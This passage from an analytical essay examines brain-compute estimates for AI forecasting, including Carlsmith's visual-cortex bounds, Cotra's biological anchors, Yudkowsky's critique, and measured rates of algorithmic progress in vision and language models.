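Carlsmith used his visual-cortex estimates only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is not much too low. An upper bound suits that purpose because it would show that some amount of computing power in the range is enough.

Better software seems at first to strengthen his argument. If f is 1% of V1, then for the whole-brain figure to exceed 1e17, EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second would have to use between 1/300 and 1/3,000 of the FLOP/s needed to match that tissue. With GhostNetV3, the share would have to be between 1/750 and 1/7,500, which seems even harder to believe.

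Most of that gain is an illusion, because a smaller classifier doesn't change T, the compute per image that human-level recognition takes. Solving E = T × r / f for T shows what an estimate of 1e17 would require:

**T = E × f / r**

With E at 1e17, r at ten images a second and f between 0.003% and 0.03%, T is between 3e11 and 3e12 FLOPs per image. By this test, Carlsmith's range is too low only if human-level recognition takes more than that, regardless of which network holds the ImageNet record.

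ViT-L exceeds average human accuracy on altered photographs at about 6e10 operations per image, a fifth of the lower threshold. This gives some support to Carlsmith's inference, though only for recognition at a glance. The neuron models that need less computation and followed his report also support it.

A fall in the estimate gives much less reason to lower the range. Using GhostNetV3 with k and f unchanged lowers the bottom of the low case to 4e12 FLOP/s, just under Carlsmith's minimum of 1e13. We could conclude that 4e12 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain only if we trusted the scaling as well as the smallest k and the largest f in his table. The same reasoning applied to chess would imply that about 2e9 instructions per second is enough for everything a person can do.

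## Using a dated estimate in a forecast

To predict when a machine could do a job, a forecaster compares the compute the job requires with the compute someone could afford, and looks for the year in which the two meet. A functional estimate gives the requirement for one year only, the year of the network behind it. Moving it to another year takes a halving time:

**requirement in year t = requirement in year t₀ × 2^(−(t − t₀) / h)**

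Here t₀ is the date of the network and h is the halving time in years.

### Frozen estimates and double counting

Suppose the compute needed for human-level recognition halves every 30 months. EfficientNet-B2 dates from May 2019, and November 2026 is seven and a half years later. By then, the compute needed would have halved three times, falling by a factor of 8.

A forecaster can go wrong by leaving out algorithmic progress or by counting it twice. Double counting can easily happen by accident when someone updates the estimate with a 2026 network, which already needs only an eighth of the compute, and then also applies the yearly rate of progress from 2019.

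| Treatment of Carlsmith's middle case | Result for November 2026 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 2019 network, no adjustment | 1e15–1e16 |
| 2019 network, 30-month halving applied once | 1.3e14–1.3e15 |
| 2026 network, no further adjustment | 1.3e14–1.3e15 |
| 2026 network, and the halving applied as well | 1.6e13–1.6e14 |

If the price of hardware also halves every 30 months, the cost of the job halves every 15 months. An eightfold error then moves the forecast of when someone can afford the job by three years and nine months, later for the frozen estimate and earlier for the double-counted one.

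The overlap is often only partial, which makes it harder to spot. A forecaster who switches to GhostNetV3, from 2024, but starts the yearly rate in 2020 because Carlsmith published then, counts four years of algorithmic progress twice. Forecasters can also count hardware progress twice if they combine a rate based on cost with a separate trend in chip prices. For example, the cost of reaching DAWNBench's ImageNet target fell 184-fold partly because chips became cheaper and faster.

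The example assumes that the compute needed for human-level recognition falls along with the compute needed for ordinary classification. If only C falls, k rises to match, so the factor of 8 doesn't apply even once.

A mechanistic estimate has no t₀, because counting synapses doesn't involve a program. Dividing Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s by a yearly rate of software progress would therefore make no sense. But using it undated as the requirement for AI would be odd too, since the same method would have given the same number in 1980, when programmers knew far less about how to use 1e15 FLOP/s.

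### How the biological-anchors report attached a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) addresses this problem openly. It estimates how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. It then assumes that this requirement falls in later years and compares it with the compute a developer could afford.

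Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, but she assumes that a transformative model would run on about 1e16. The extra factor of ten is a judgement about how good 2020 architectures were compared with the brain, so the 1e16 figure is tied to that year. The factor applies only to brain estimates that don't already depend on software. A functional estimate based on a 2019 network already reflects 2019 software, so anyone who uses one in Cotra's model should leave the factor out.

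The 1e16 is per "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much data as a person does in a second. Training is a separate and much larger sum:

**training compute = FLOPs per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points**

She called the middle term the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research project might need months for each data point. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and named this her biggest uncertainty.

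The number of data points needed depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. From the ratios in existing networks, she estimated about 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. A model of that size needs around 1e13 data points on her central assumptions. With a horizon of 30 seconds, training takes 1e16 × 30 × 1e13, or 3e30 FLOPs, the same amount of computation as running the model at human speed for about ten million years.

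An error in the estimate of running compute produces a larger error in the estimate of training compute. The number of parameters scales in proportion to running compute, and the number of data points scales with parameters to the power of about 0.8, so training compute scales with running compute to the power of about 1.8. If the true running compute is ten times lower than estimated, training takes about 63 times less compute.

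Three of her six "anchors" use this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth uses the same figure for the computation needed to run the model, but assumes only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. The other two take the total training computation from biology, using either the computation in one brain up to the age of 32 or the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Each anchor has its own rate of software progress and its own limit on that progress.

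| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOPs) | Halving time (years) | Largest reduction after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 | 100,000-fold |

According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she gave the three horizon-based anchors a combined 65% of the weight and reserved 10% for the chance that every anchor was too low. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

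The report takes its rates of progress from training records and applies them to training compute, so it does not mix training compute with running compute. A user of its template spreadsheet could still make both dating mistakes. The spreadsheet starts in 2025, uses the 2020 requirements, and has a row for adjusting them to the new starting year. Leaving that row at zero omits five years of progress, which is a factor of almost six at a two-year halving time. Lowering the estimate of running compute to match a 2026 network, while also letting the training requirement fall from its 2020 value, would count six years of progress twice.

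### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no such adjustment could make the method work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Yudkowsky imagines a series of conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988. Moravec put the brain at 1e13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

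In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only available computing power. Biology provides one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's, and that data point does not determine how much any other method needs.

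He illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in a long sequence of fast steps. A chip can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in sequence, but a thousand sequential steps can't generally be done in parallel. He therefore expects that people who really understood the problem could build a mind with fewer operations than a brain uses.

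Cotra's defenders answered that FLOPs are more informative than watts. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more compute, and they began to do well at vision and speech as their compute came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Nothing similar holds for electricity. This is a good reason to measure progress in FLOPs, but it doesn't show that the brain's compute marks a threshold.

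A second reply treats the forecast as a bound. One enormous training run is only one route to transformative AI, and someone may take a cheaper route before anyone can afford such a run. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, explains that Cotra found the single-run scenario useful as an upper bound, saw other reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on using it as a central estimate. Yudkowsky objected that even a bound requires the method to work, and he suspected that an enlarged GPT-style model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

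He was wrong on that narrower point, since larger models kept improving. His general argument holds up better, and the examples of chess and multiplication support it. It applies only partly to a functional estimate, which starts from a machine that exists, so its C is enough for the task that machine does. The argument still applies to k and f, which are used to extend that count to abilities no machine had shown.

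### How the assumed rate of progress fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed Cotra's forecast using John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, which compared its inputs with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close. But her assumptions imply that software becomes about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Over six years, the compute required would fall 5-fold at her rate and 730-fold at Epoch AI's.

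With smaller errors in the same direction included, "effective compute" (compute multiplied by software efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into the later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra said she spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and lengthened it for two reasons. Many researchers had worked directly on ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet work directly on training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

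Alexander attributes the error to the target, since AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019 and frontier AI is hard. That explains most of the error. The vision rate, a 16-month halving time, equals 0.75 halvings a year. Cotra adjusted this down to about 0.4, while Epoch AI's figure is about 1.6. So roughly 30% of the gap came from her adjustment, and the other 70% came from the vision rate being too slow for the systems she was forecasting.

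The comparison is limited because Epoch AI's 3.0 is itself a statistical estimate with a wide margin of error, and the 2030 date has not arrived. It also does not test the brain figure, because a better growth rate would improve the forecast whether or not 1e16 FLOP/s was right.

When growth is fast, an error in the brain estimate has little effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in running compute becomes a 63-fold error in training compute. That moves the date by a little over three years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and by less than two years at 10.7-fold growth. The shift would be larger in later years if spending stopped growing.

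### Rates outside vision

Cotra's other evidence came from mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in planning and logistics. Hernandez and Brown reported that better software halved the time to solve a standard set of these problems every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. In a 2022 comparison of solvers from around 2001 and 2020, Koch and colleagues found that better algorithms had made solving 50 times faster, a halving of the time about every 40 months. They thought the bigger advance was in problems the old solvers could not finish at all, which a speed comparison has to leave out.

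Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) review these results in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and add a measurement for language. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, they fitted an equation to published results. In their equation, one part of a model's prediction error shrinks with more parameters and another shrinks with more training data. The equation treats each year of progress as multiplying both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

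The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months for vision and half the 16 months that Cotra started from. An early version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The published interval is wider, at 2 to 22 months, even though it covers only 90%. Over five years, the compute needed would fall 7-fold with a 22-month halving time, 180-fold with an eight-month one, and a billion-fold with a two-month one.

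The measurement also covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements such as teaching the model to reason in steps.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered more abilities by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. If two models took different tests, a third model that took both makes them comparable. The researchers then related each model's capability to its training compute:

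**capability = s × ln(training compute) + b**

The slope s is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate them, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Every model in a generation uses the same training recipe, so the larger ones are better only because of compute. This gave an average s of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year, which means it halved every four and a half months.

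The result depends heavily on s, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. The first two LLaMA generations imply values of 5 and 4, but the third implies 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Gains that depend on scale

Both language studies assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute at every size. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this, and that compute requirements might fall faster at 1e25 FLOPs than at 1e21. In the 2024 study, equations in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted almost as well as the chosen one. That study also describes a gain that varies with size, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Published in 2022, the rule cuts the compute for the largest models by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the model.

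In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They measured the effect of some innovations by removing them one at a time from small models, and used published figures for others. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so the gain is very large for a frontier model and modest for a small one.

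This is a serious problem for anyone applying a rate from one field to another. A sixfold yearly gain at the scale of frontier language models may not occur at the scale of an image classifier small enough to run on a phone. A rate from small models may also not hold for large ones. Cotra ran into this problem when she applied a rate from small vision networks to the largest models anyone might train.

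### Why a training rate does not fit running compute

All of these rates describe training, so they don't apply to C. Applying a sixfold yearly fall to EfficientNet-B2 for seven and a half years would divide its 1e9 FLOPs per image by about 690,000. That would leave roughly 1,500 FLOPs for a 67,600-pixel image, which is less than one operation per pixel. The best published networks still need hundreds of millions of FLOPs per image.

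The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* shows part of the reason for the difference. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. Running an ordinary language model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each word or piece of a word, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Progress that lets a model learn from less data therefore reduces training compute but not running compute. If an eight-month halving of training compute came equally from needing fewer parameters and needing less data, each would halve every 16 months, and so would running compute. If it came entirely from needing less data, running compute would not fall.

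Two newer practices widen the gap between the rates. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, get better results from the same amount of training by using more compute on every question. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so some of the sixfold gain they found may have come with a rise in running compute. Distillation lowers running compute but requires extra training, and they left distilled models out.

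Prices are an imperfect substitute for the number of operations, because what a company charges for a million words also depends on its chips, profit margin and competitors.

### What a forecaster can use today

In 2020 nobody could measure how much compute a machine would need for tasks that no machine could do, so forecasters used estimates of the brain's compute instead. Machines can now do many of those tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts time horizons well, and that time horizons had been doubling every four or five months.

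A forecaster interested in such tasks can extrapolate from that record without estimating k or f, and a developer can count the operations its model uses on each task. The tests may not resemble real work, and the forecasts can be imprecise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an interval of about 3 to 30 weeks for the time horizon in October 2028. But new results can correct such forecasts within months, whereas no result since 2020 has settled what fraction of the brain classifies photographs.

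Functional estimates are still useful when there is no working system to measure, such as a robot that could see and handle objects as well as a person in any home. If the conditions for an upper bound hold, an estimate of 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s suggests that a computer of that speed is fast enough for the visual part of the job. Someone who has such a computer but can't get the robot to see well enough should look for a better program or better training data before buying more hardware. The estimate does not indicate when either will be found.
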